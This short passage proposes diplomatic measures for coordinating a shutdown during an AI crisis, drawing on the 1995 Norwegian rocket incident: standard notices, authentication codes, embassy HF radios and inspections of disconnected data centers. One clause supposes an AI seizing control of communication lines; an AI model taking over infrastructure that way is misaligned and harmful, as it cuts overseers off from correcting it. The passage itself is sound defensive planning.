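A warning only helps if it reaches the right people. In January 1995 Norway launched a research rocket after notifying Russia, but the notice never got to the Russian radar crews. They reported a possible missile, and President Yeltsin's nuclear briefcase was activated before the rocket fell into the sea.

Governments could agree on a standard notice saying which region is being shut down, when and for how long, and confirming that military forces are staying where they are. Diplomats could exchange printed codes for proving that a notice is genuine. Each embassy would need an HF radio and trained operators in case the usual lines were down or the AI controlled them. At 75 bits a second, a page of 3,000 characters would take a little over five minutes to send. Inviting the other country's diplomats to see a disconnected data center would take longer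 but might be more convincing.
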